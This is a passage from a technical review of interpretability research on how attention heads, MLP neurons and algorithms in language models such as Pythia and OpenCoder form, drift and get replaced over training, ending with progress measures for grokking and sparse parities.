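Some of this turnover is almost inevitable because, under the definition of a fact-answer head, a tiny change on one prompt can change a head's role. Suppose a head appears in the circuit for only one of the 19 capital cities, and the answer is a single token. Its score for the whole relation is 1/19, or 0.05, which is too low for a relation-answer head, but its score for that one fact is 1, so it counts as a fact-answer head. If it then appears for a second capital, its relation score rises to 2/19, or 0.105, and it becomes a relation-answer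 head. If it instead drops out of the circuit for the first capital, it has no role.

Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the fact-answer heads in the final model and those in the last snapshot before it, which they take as a sign of frequent role changes. But that snapshot comes at 838 billion tokens, so the comparison spans nearly 70% of training. An overlap of 0.2 over that stretch is low, though well above the roughly 0.05 expected for two random sets of 99 heads.

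The MLPs changed much less than the heads. Most began in the general role, and many moved to the relation-answer role between about 146 billion and 167 billion tokens. Role changes were rare overall, and Hakimi and colleagues found almost none from the middle layers onwards.

This comparison favours the MLPs, however, because each one contains thousands of neurons, which could change roles without changing the label of the whole layer. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a unit this large is likely to look general whatever its neurons do. They also suggest that their threshold of 0.9 for MLPs, compared with 0.1 for heads, might make the MLPs look more general than they are, but a higher threshold should have the opposite effect because it is harder to meet. At 0.1, nearly every MLP would probably count as general throughout training and look even more stable. A fairer test would treat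 all 32 heads in a layer as one unit, or follow individual neurons as closely as individual heads.

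## Does a circuit keep changing after the behaviour has settled?

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units for this question, but researchers can now follow individual neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, and Pythia-1b has 8,192 of them in each of its 16 layers. Most circuit researchers had avoided neurons because they thought single neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons work about as well as the features from sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's subject-verb agreement. Neurons also keep their numbering throughout a training run, so researchers can compare them across checkpoints without a learned dictionary.

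In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues used this approach to follow subject-verb agreement through one training run of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds.

### Necessary and sufficient neurons

Each test pair has a base sentence $b$, such as "The key to the cabinet", which takes "is", and a source sentence $s$, such as "The keys to the cabinet", which takes "are". The agreement gap $G$ is the average of $\log(p(\text{is})/p(\text{are}))$, so it should be positive on $b$ and negative on $s$. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, it is +3.48 on $b$ and −3.48 on $s$, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

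For a set of components $C$, Yao and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

Necessity is the fraction of the gap that disappears when $C$ is fixed at its average value over many sentences. For sufficiency, the model runs on "The key to the cabinet" while $C$ takes the values it would have on "The keys to the cabinet". A sufficiency of 100% means this swap changes the prediction as much as changing the noun itself does.

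If averaging a set of neurons lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.74, the set is 50% necessary. The set is 50% sufficient only if the swap brings the gap to zero, since $3.48/6.96 = 0.5$. At that point, a few neurons carrying "plural" exactly offset everything else in the model that still carries "singular".

To measure how concentrated the circuit is, Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position by a gradient estimate of how much each supports the right verb. They then looked for $k_{50}$, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that is at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so a $k_{50}$ of 555 means that 512 neurons were too few and 1,024 were enough.

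### Fewer neurons, different heads

The models learn subject-verb agreement early. Up to step 512, they assign higher probability to singular verbs whatever the subject, so they get almost no pairs fully right. By step 2,000, the ten Pythia-410m runs have a median accuracy of 96.9%. Between then and the end of training, median accuracy falls to 91.7%, while the median gap barely changes, from 3.35 to 3.39.

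The circuit changes much more. The table follows Pythia-1b, with each head scored by its necessity or sufficiency, whichever is lower.

| Step | $k_{50}$ | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
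| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neuron set changed mainly by losing members. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set.

In the Pythia-410m runs, $k_{50}$ was between 345 and 766 at step 2,000, and it ended between 6 and 58 in the eight runs that trained normally. Most of the fall came well before the halfway point of training, which is about where Yao and colleagues report that $k_{50}$ levels off. In eight of the ten runs, it was 29 or less by step 18,000, an eighth of the way through. In two of the normal runs it later rose, from 23 to 48 and from 24 to 58, while most of the earlier neurons stayed in the set.

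The other two runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in their training loss, which van der Wal and colleagues had already identified. In both, $k_{50}$ jumped at the spike. Seed 3 kept its agreement ability and later returned to a small set of neurons, but none of the 12 in its set at step 50,000 were among the final 30. Seed 4 lost much of the ability, relearned it late in training, and ended with a $k_{50}$ of 255. So a normal run keeps a core of neurons for most of training, but a disruption can replace nearly all of them.

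None of the eleven models has the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This is a strict criterion, because the third head often does very little. In the final Pythia-1b, it scores only 6.4%. The leading head is a better guide, and it changed in Pythia-1b and in six of the ten Pythia-410m runs. Of those six runs, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

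"Sparsification" describes the neurons well, but in most of these runs the heads that carry their signal didn't become more concentrated. In Pythia-1b the leading head's score rose from 49% to 67%, but in eight of the ten Pythia-410m runs the final leader scored lower than the leader at step 2,000. In seed 8, for example, the score fell from 85% to 49%.

### How the signal changed route

Yao and colleagues tested which head a neuron's signal passes through. They replaced the neuron's value with its value from the other sentence, then repeated the swap while holding one head's signal fixed. For example, if the swap has a sufficiency of 5% on its own and 2% with L13 H7 held fixed, 3 percentage points of the sufficiency pass through L13 H7.

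Early in Pythia-1b's training, the most important neurons acted mainly through attention head L15 H7. Many then acted through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most acted through L13 H7. This shift could have happened without any change in the neurons before layer 13. Any later head can use their output, so L13 H7 may have learned to use a signal that was already there.

The new route also lets the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 act on the number signal, because L13 H7 delivers it early enough. L15 H7 and L15 H2 are in the last layer, so they can only affect the logits directly, like head (11, 0) in Pythia-160m. The gradient scores suggest that the MLPs did come to act on the signal, since the highest score of any neuron at the prediction position rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end.

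This complicates the claim that the circuit shrinks, because $k_{50}$ counts neurons only at the subject, and computation could have moved to other positions. With a 70% threshold instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1b rises again at the final checkpoint, which Yao and colleagues attribute to neurons at the prediction position. L13 H7 also came to draw some of the signal from the preposition, which had contributed almost nothing at first.

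A separate check still suggests that the concentration is real. Yao and colleagues took the 1,024 top-ranked neurons, counting all the relevant positions together, and measured how much they added to the effect of the heads alone. The top 16 accounted for 12% of the added necessity at step 2,000 and 52% at the end.

The behaviour also keeps changing a little. Pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% of pairs at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, even though its average gap grew. The final errors occur when the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The guard near the doctors". The reorganisation could have caused them, but nobody has tested whether the new route is more prone to these errors than the old one.

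### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a circuit for the final checkpoint of Pythia-1b from 18 neurons and attention head L13 H7. Ten of the neurons are at the subject. They are nearly inactive on singular nouns and non-nouns but strongly active on plurals, so the model seems to treat singular as the default. L13 H7 carries the signal to the end of the phrase, almost entirely along a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. The other eight neurons then act on the verb. Three of them favour the correct form and five oppose it, and ablating those five together increases the agreement gap by about 25%.

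Replacing all the circuit's values with their averages lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. Swapping in values from the other sentence brings the gap to −2.29, so the circuit is 83% sufficient. Using every neuron in the same layers and positions, which is more than 6,000 times as many neurons, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. The circuit also works on sentences it wasn't built from, including 80 from Wikipedia, where it is 73% necessary and 82% sufficient.

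The circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb. On phrases such as "The guard near the doctors often", its sufficiency drops to 42%. The neurons that act on the verb may depend on the preceding word being a noun.

Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 candidate neurons, some chosen by gradient score and others picked after an earlier analysis, and removed three that made little difference, leaving 18. They describe the result as one route rather than the whole mechanism. It leaves out L15 H2, the neurons at the preposition, and the layer 0 MLP, which may be where the model first computes the noun's number. They did not build an equivalent circuit for step 2,000, so comparing the 18 neurons with the early $k_{50}$ of 555 would exaggerate how much the circuit shrank.

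### Neurons in a code model

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found much less stability among neurons. The study follows OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly to write code, through 35 checkpoints from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. It covers 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the built-in function `len`.

For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activity when the construct's token plays its grammatical role with its activity when the same token appears elsewhere, such as "for" inside a comment. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest difference are the construct's carriers. To measure noise, Wilam drew two sets of prompts for each construct. At any one checkpoint, the carriers from the two sets overlap by about 84%, so only turnover above about 16% counts as change.

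For 16 constructs, the grammar also determines what comes next at certain points, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Measuring the loss at these points produced 24 series. From 84 billion tokens (4% of training) onward, the loss was flat in 20 series and rose in the other four.

The carriers kept changing throughout training. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise was 40% just after 84 billion tokens and still 30% near the end. Wilam had predicted that most constructs would settle, but found none that did. An earlier version of the settling rule had identified 12 constructs as settling, all at the same late checkpoint, but only because it compared checkpoints near the end with closer neighbours. When Wilam added artificial settling to the data, the corrected rule detected 99% of abrupt cases but missed every gradual case placed at 1 trillion tokens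 or later, so some constructs could have been settling slowly towards the end.

Wilam tested whether the old carriers still mattered by removing them from the finished model. Removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did, which corresponds to lowering the correct token's probability by a further factor of about 1.5. Removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens raised the loss by only 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. The function had largely moved to other neurons, although the old set may have kept some of it.

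Wilam also concludes that the model relies more on its current carriers as training continues, because the extra loss grew from 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens to 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. The last increase is uncertain because the intervals for the two later values, 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70, overlap almost completely.

Neurons that left a carrier set returned 57% of the time, while similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment entered it 17% of the time. But the full set never reassembled. Wilam suggests that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons that can carry it, and that training keeps changing which of them do. Random noise in training would keep the weights moving among many equally good arrangements.

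If a hidden layer keeps drifting, later parts of the network have to keep adjusting to maintain performance. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a theoretical model in which the output weights continually realign with a drifting hidden layer. When the output weights were frozen and the hidden layer drifted without a learning signal, performance got much worse.

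The two studies of neurons select them differently, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Yao and colleagues, who found that the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b kept most of its core from step 18,000 on, chose a few dozen neurons for their estimated effect on the verb. Wilam chose thousands for how strongly they respond, whether or not the model uses them. Wilam's sets also have a fixed size, so they can't shrink as the agreement circuit did. OpenCoder also trained for more than three times as many steps as Pythia, at a constant learning rate, whereas Pythia's rate falls during training, which probably slows any drift. Scoring OpenCoder's neurons by their effect on the next token would show whether its constructs also have a small, stable core.

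### What whole heads and layers hide

Describing a circuit only in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers could hide most of what changed in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit. The description would show L13 H7 replacing the two heads in layer 15, but its list of MLP layers could stay the same even as the number of neurons fell from 555 to 31. Hakimi and colleagues labelled whole MLPs, so they could have missed similar changes.

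Mixture-of-experts models allow a direct comparison of stability at the level of neurons and of larger components, because each layer contains many separate MLP blocks, called experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, and ranked experts by the total for their neurons. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, the median rank correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. In a second model, OpenMoE, the medians were 0.92 and 0.84. These small changes add up over pretraining, and between the first and last checkpoints the correlation for neurons was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

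Part of the difference between the levels is statistical, because adding up many neurons averages out their individual changes. But Zhou and colleagues found many intervals in which the share of tokens sent to each expert barely changed while the ranking of neurons shifted considerably. Their score measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not whether a particular task depends on it, so it can't show that any one circuit was rewired.

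Late changes can be visible even in circuits made of whole components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) tracks circuits of heads and MLPs in OLMo-2-1B, whose training ends with a short stage on selected data at a falling learning rate. The IOI circuit's necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until that last stage, and 9% to 13% afterwards. But IOI accuracy was also changing more than accuracy on most other tasks, so this isn't a case of a circuit changing after the behaviour had settled.

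### Is the early circuit a scaffold?

Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the early, diffuse agreement circuit serves as a scaffold for the sparse one, but they did not test this.

The overlap between neuron sets in Pythia-1b is some evidence that a circuit keeps most of its neurons as training continues. Of the 83 neurons in the set at step 5,000, 70 were already in it at step 2,000. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a different pattern in a small network that first memorised its training data and only later generalised. In that network, a sparse group of neurons took over from a largely separate dense group.

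The Pythia-410m runs fit the idea less well. Only 33% to 76% of the neurons in each run's set at step 5,000 had been in its set at step 2,000, even though the earlier set was usually much larger. This overlap is far above the roughly 0.5% expected by chance, but many neurons still joined after the model could already do the task. The main head in the final Pythia-1b circuit also had almost no part in the early one.

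Even complete overlap between the early, diffuse circuit and the later, sparse one wouldn't show that the first was a scaffold, because a scaffold would have to cause the sparse circuit to form. The early neurons might only be where a more general process starts. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found such a process in small networks that learned to predict what an animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. The loss fell quickly and then levelled off, while the number of active units kept falling for far longer. The same happened in nearly all of their simulations with other tasks and learning rules, but not under ordinary gradient descent without noise.

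Their explanation is that many solutions perform equally well, and noise slowly pushes the network towards those where small changes to the weights do the least harm. In these networks, such solutions had fewer active units, so the explanation doesn't involve a scaffold. Unlike these networks, Pythia is still learning about other text while the agreement circuit shrinks, so competition from other tasks for the same neurons could also make the circuit smaller.

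A researcher could separate these explanations by disabling the early agreement neurons at step 2,000 and continuing training. If a sparse circuit formed just as quickly from other neurons, it wouldn't need the early ones as a scaffold. Changing the amount of training noise, for example through the batch size, would test the other explanation, because noise strongly affected how fast Ratzon and colleagues' networks became sparse.

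Seed 3 of Pythia-410m accidentally comes close to the first experiment. After its loss spike, it formed a new sparse set that included none of the 12 neurons it had used before, so a sparse circuit doesn't depend on those particular neurons. But its $k_{50}$ rose before falling again, and the temporary larger set could have been a new scaffold.

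## Does training ever replace one algorithm with another?

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b changed its neurons and its route but still carried the subject's number to the verb. The IOI circuit also seems to have kept its steps when its heads changed. Training replaces an algorithm only if the model's answers on the same task depend on one procedure at first and later on steps that this procedure doesn't contain. A new head that performs an old step doesn't count, and neither does a head that takes up a role in another task.

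Two algorithms can give the same answer on every training example, so accuracy may not reveal a change from one to the other. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the network on inputs where the two algorithms give different answers, or by ablating a step that only one of them uses.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

A language model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can often continue with "Cairo". This is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. An induction head can't copy the answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Function-vector heads (FV heads) can help because their output encodes the task itself, here "name the capital". If a researcher adds that output to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model will often do the task.

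Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in each prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's FV score is

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

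where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

The top 2% of heads by function vector (FV) score are mostly not the top 2% by induction score, and seven of the 12 models have no head in both groups. But the scores are correlated, and in most models FV heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top induction heads therefore removes some FV behaviour too. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt also ablated induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, and ablated FV heads while sparing the top induction heads.

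In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads hurt it substantially. The gap grew with model size. In Pythia-70m, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues had credited induction heads with in-context learning based on a different measure, which was how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than FV heads for that measure in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models got larger.

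In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and FV heads at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model and seem to have chosen the heads from the finished models, so they could have missed a head that briefly encoded tasks but ended training as neither type.

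These heads clearly changed roles, but it is less clear that the models changed their algorithm for few-shot learning. If they did, ablating induction heads should ruin few-shot answers early in training, for example at step 5,000, and make little difference later. Few-shot accuracy did start to rise when induction heads formed, long before FV heads were strong. But Yin and Steinhardt report ablations only for finished models, and some of the early rise could come from prompts whose answer already appears among the examples.

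One conjecture is that induction is a stepping stone to the function vector (FV) mechanism, which replaces it because it works better. Another is that an FV head combines induction with a second mechanism, and its induction score might fall as it divides its attention among more tasks. Neither idea fits all the evidence. The first doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores. FV heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal, which is evidence against the second.

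### Does the later mechanism need induction?

Timing alone can't show whether induction heads cause in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to influence the formation of induction heads. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is evidence that induction helps cause in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it, but few-shot learning needs a separate test.

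Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps. They ignored the loss at every token that induction could have predicted, meaning every token that completed a pair already seen in the text. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. They call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once.

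| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeds 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks such as naming capitals | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When Şahin and colleagues instead ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, copying accuracy at step 5,000 was 93.5%, so having less training signal doesn't explain the drop. FV heads still formed under HAPAX, and few-shot accuracy still depended on them. When the examples didn't include the right answer, few-shot ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. FV heads can therefore form without a large group of strong induction heads.

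HAPAX leads in the last row partly because copying misleads the ordinary model when the examples contain only wrong labels. On a sentiment task, the ordinary model scored 64.6% when the right label could appear in the examples and 2.7% when it could not. This gap also shows how much copying can raise few-shot scores, which is a reason for caution about the early rise that Yin and Steinhardt saw.

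The stepping-stone idea could still hold in a weaker form, in which FV heads depend on the matching that induction heads do but not on the copying. HAPAX did not eliminate matching. One strong induction head remained, and others still attended to the matching token, although six of the top ten lowered its probability.

The two models may also use different circuits to reach their answers. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but reduced the HAPAX model's accuracy less. Training also stopped soon after the step where FV heads appear in Pythia. The main results come from one seed, though two further seeds showed similar trends.

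### A strategy that appears and then fades

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer replacement in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture for the network to label. One of the first two pictures always showed the same character as the third. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

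The network can therefore solve the task in two ways. In matching, it finds the picture of the same character and copies the label beside it. In recall, it learns which label belongs to each character and picks that label out of the two in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call matching "in-context learning" and recall "context-constrained in-weights learning".

Swapping the labels shows whether the network is using matching or recall. Suppose character X has always had label 24 and character Y label 25, but the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X. Matching gives 25 and recall gives 24. Early in training the network's answers followed matching, and later they followed recall. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. This is a change of algorithm rather than a change in which components run the same algorithm, because the network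 came to use different information to answer the same question.

Most of the change was in the first layer. At each label, its heads at first attended to the picture just before, and so recorded which character the label accompanied. Later they attended to the label itself. The second layer copied a label to the output throughout. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into checkpoints saved after the initial plateau, behaviour hardly changed. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the shift. The second-layer heads therefore kept their function while the algorithm around them changed, the reverse of what happened in Pythia-160m's IOI circuit.

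Matching forms faster, so it appears first, but recall eventually achieves a lower loss and displaces it. Singh and colleagues suspected that matching is limited by having to recognise two different drawings as the same character. When they made the third picture identical to its match, matching persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

The strategies also share parts, which helps matching form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, so that only matching could work. It learned much more slowly than a network whose data allowed both strategies. Giving the slower network the second layer of a network that had ended up using recall removed the delay. That layer had already been through a matching phase, so they repeated the test with networks trained on data that only recall could solve. Second layers taken after about 10 million to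 32 million training sequences still made matching possible, but earlier and later ones did not. Even a one-layer network can learn recall without matching.

They condensed this account into a loss function for four vectors:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

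Starred vectors are the targets. Matching needs $a$, recall needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all its parts work. The constant $\mu$ is an error that matching can never remove, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping both $a$ and $d$. In simulations, $a$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, which made recall slower to learn. Matching formed first and then faded as recall grew, but it stayed when $\mu$ was set to zero.

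Matching never emerged when the training data had few characters and few drawings of each. In one variant with MLPs, it faded and later returned, which makes it hard to call any strategy final. In the 12-layer network, it faded much more slowly and hadn't disappeared by the end of the run. These networks show that a transformer can replace one working algorithm with another, but they don't show how often language models do so.

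### Copying before suppression

Pythia-160m's early preference for the wrong name in IOI is not another replacement, though the model may seem to switch from choosing the repeated name to discarding it. To count as one, the early copying would have to have solved the task and then stopped mattering, but copying "John" never solved IOI. At step 2,000, the model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

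Dahiya and Blondin's evidence suggests that the algorithm was still incomplete at step 2,000. They replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with random vectors in layers 3 to 5. This raised the logit difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 in the finished model. The signal at that position was harmful while the model could not yet use it properly, but the finished model depends on it. The group of heads whose copying did harm at step 2,000 also became useful later in training.

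L8 H9, the head that later suppresses "John", developed as follows.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct push on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head learned where to attend before it learned to suppress strongly. At step 3,000, its attention was close to the final level, but it suppressed "John" only about a fifth as strongly as it later would.

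Dahiya and Blondin chose L8 H9 because replacing its output did the most damage in the finished model, and then traced it back through training. They could therefore have missed a head that suppressed "John" earlier and later stopped. They also followed larger groups of heads, including in a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints 50 steps apart around the dip. In that model, the copying group was reliably harmful by step 1,800, while the suppressing group was reliably helpful only from step 6,000. They chose those suppressing heads from the finished model too, so they could have missed earlier ones here as well. Still, the model preferred "John" on average at step 2,000, so any head suppressing "John" by then must have been too weak to outweigh the copying.

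The same order appears in other cases. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, sensitivity to the repeated name was harmful at step 1,500, when the later suppressing heads still had almost no effect. On the Greater-Than task, replacing the signal at the starting year slightly improved the scores of three Pythia models at step 1,000 but greatly lowered them at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first. A suppressing head may have little use until other heads promote the name it suppresses, or the training text may favour this order for some other reason. Disabling the copying heads during training would help to decide between these explanations. If L8 H9 then formed late or not at all, suppression would depend on copying.

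### Why IOI may have kept its algorithm

Shared parts can explain the order in which mechanisms form, but not why one later disappears. In Singh and colleagues' networks, matching disappeared because another mechanism that could do the whole task alone took longer to learn but eventually did better. In grokking, a network also learns a quick solution before a better one, first memorising its training examples and only later finding a general rule. The early copying in IOI was not a complete solution, so training could improve on it by adding suppression and keeping the copying.

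Nobody has identified a better rival to the full IOI algorithm in Pythia, which may be why its ratios stayed steady. But the ratios are a poor way to find a rival, and a version of the swapped-label test would be more direct. It could use the prompt "John went home because John was tired. Later, Mary gave a drink to". A model that discards the repeated name would favour "Mary", while one that discards the most recent name would favour "John". On the standard IOI prompt, both rules give "Mary". A model that switched rules during training would therefore keep its IOI accuracy but change its answer to the new prompt, and a researcher could check all 154 Pythia checkpoints for such a switch without first mapping a circuit.

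## Can circuit measurements reveal learning before behaviour changes?

The circuit behind an ability might grow for a long time before it is strong enough to change the model's answers. A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals that changes steadily while the model's behaviour still appears unchanged. With a reliable progress measure, researchers could tell that an ability was coming before behavioural tests detected it.

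The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network gets every training example right early on but fails on new examples for a long time, then quite suddenly starts getting those right too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside a small transformer during that delay.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113). For example, 100 and 20 sum to 120, so the answer is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The model soon got all the training pairs right, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100%.

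The trained network turns addition into rotation. It treats each number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$ on a circle, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number takes it around the circle exactly $k$ times and back to the same point, so the network never has to compute a remainder. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them using

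$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and the matching identity for the sine. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For 100 + 20 at $k=14$, the right answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998, because 15 is eight more than 7 and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. The network adds up the scores at five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and 15 scores only −0.990 at $k=35$. If all five frequencies counted equally, 7 would total 5 and 15 would total about 1.4.

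The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits increased the loss a lot, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

At any point in training, a researcher can write the network's logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and then delete some of the waves. Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the rotation method would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise its loss only slightly, but a network that relies on rotation should fail.

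Nanda and colleagues used these two losses to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training and test losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network is coming to depend on rotation even for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on the training pairs does not reveal that training is replacing one algorithm with another.

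Test performance improves late because the memorised solution still interferes with answers to new pairs. Weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller, eventually removes the memorised solution because the rotation method works with smaller weights. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

With enough training data, the test loss fell together with the training loss. Language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may rarely show a delay between the two.

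Restricted and excluded loss show that a circuit is forming, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the network's behaviour will change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in a network that learned a different kind of algebraic operation, where circuit formation lasted from epoch 2,200 to epoch 87,000.

### Measuring progress without the finished circuit

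A researcher needs to know the five key frequencies to compute restricted loss at epoch 3,000, and Nanda and colleagues found them by studying the fully trained network. Another training run might produce different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers usually derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Such measures help explain how an ability formed, but researchers can't use them to anticipate an ability that no model has yet acquired.

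An earlier study, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), avoided the problem on a simpler task. It trained networks to learn sparse parities. The input might be 50 random bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The network must find those three bits among 19,600 possible sets. Finding two of them doesn't help, because without the third, odd and even are still equally likely. Accuracy stays near 50% for most of training and then jumps.

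Barak and colleagues showed mathematically, for simplified networks, that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, so training gradually amplifies them. Random search does not explain the learning, because it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million training runs did. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the process to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short time.

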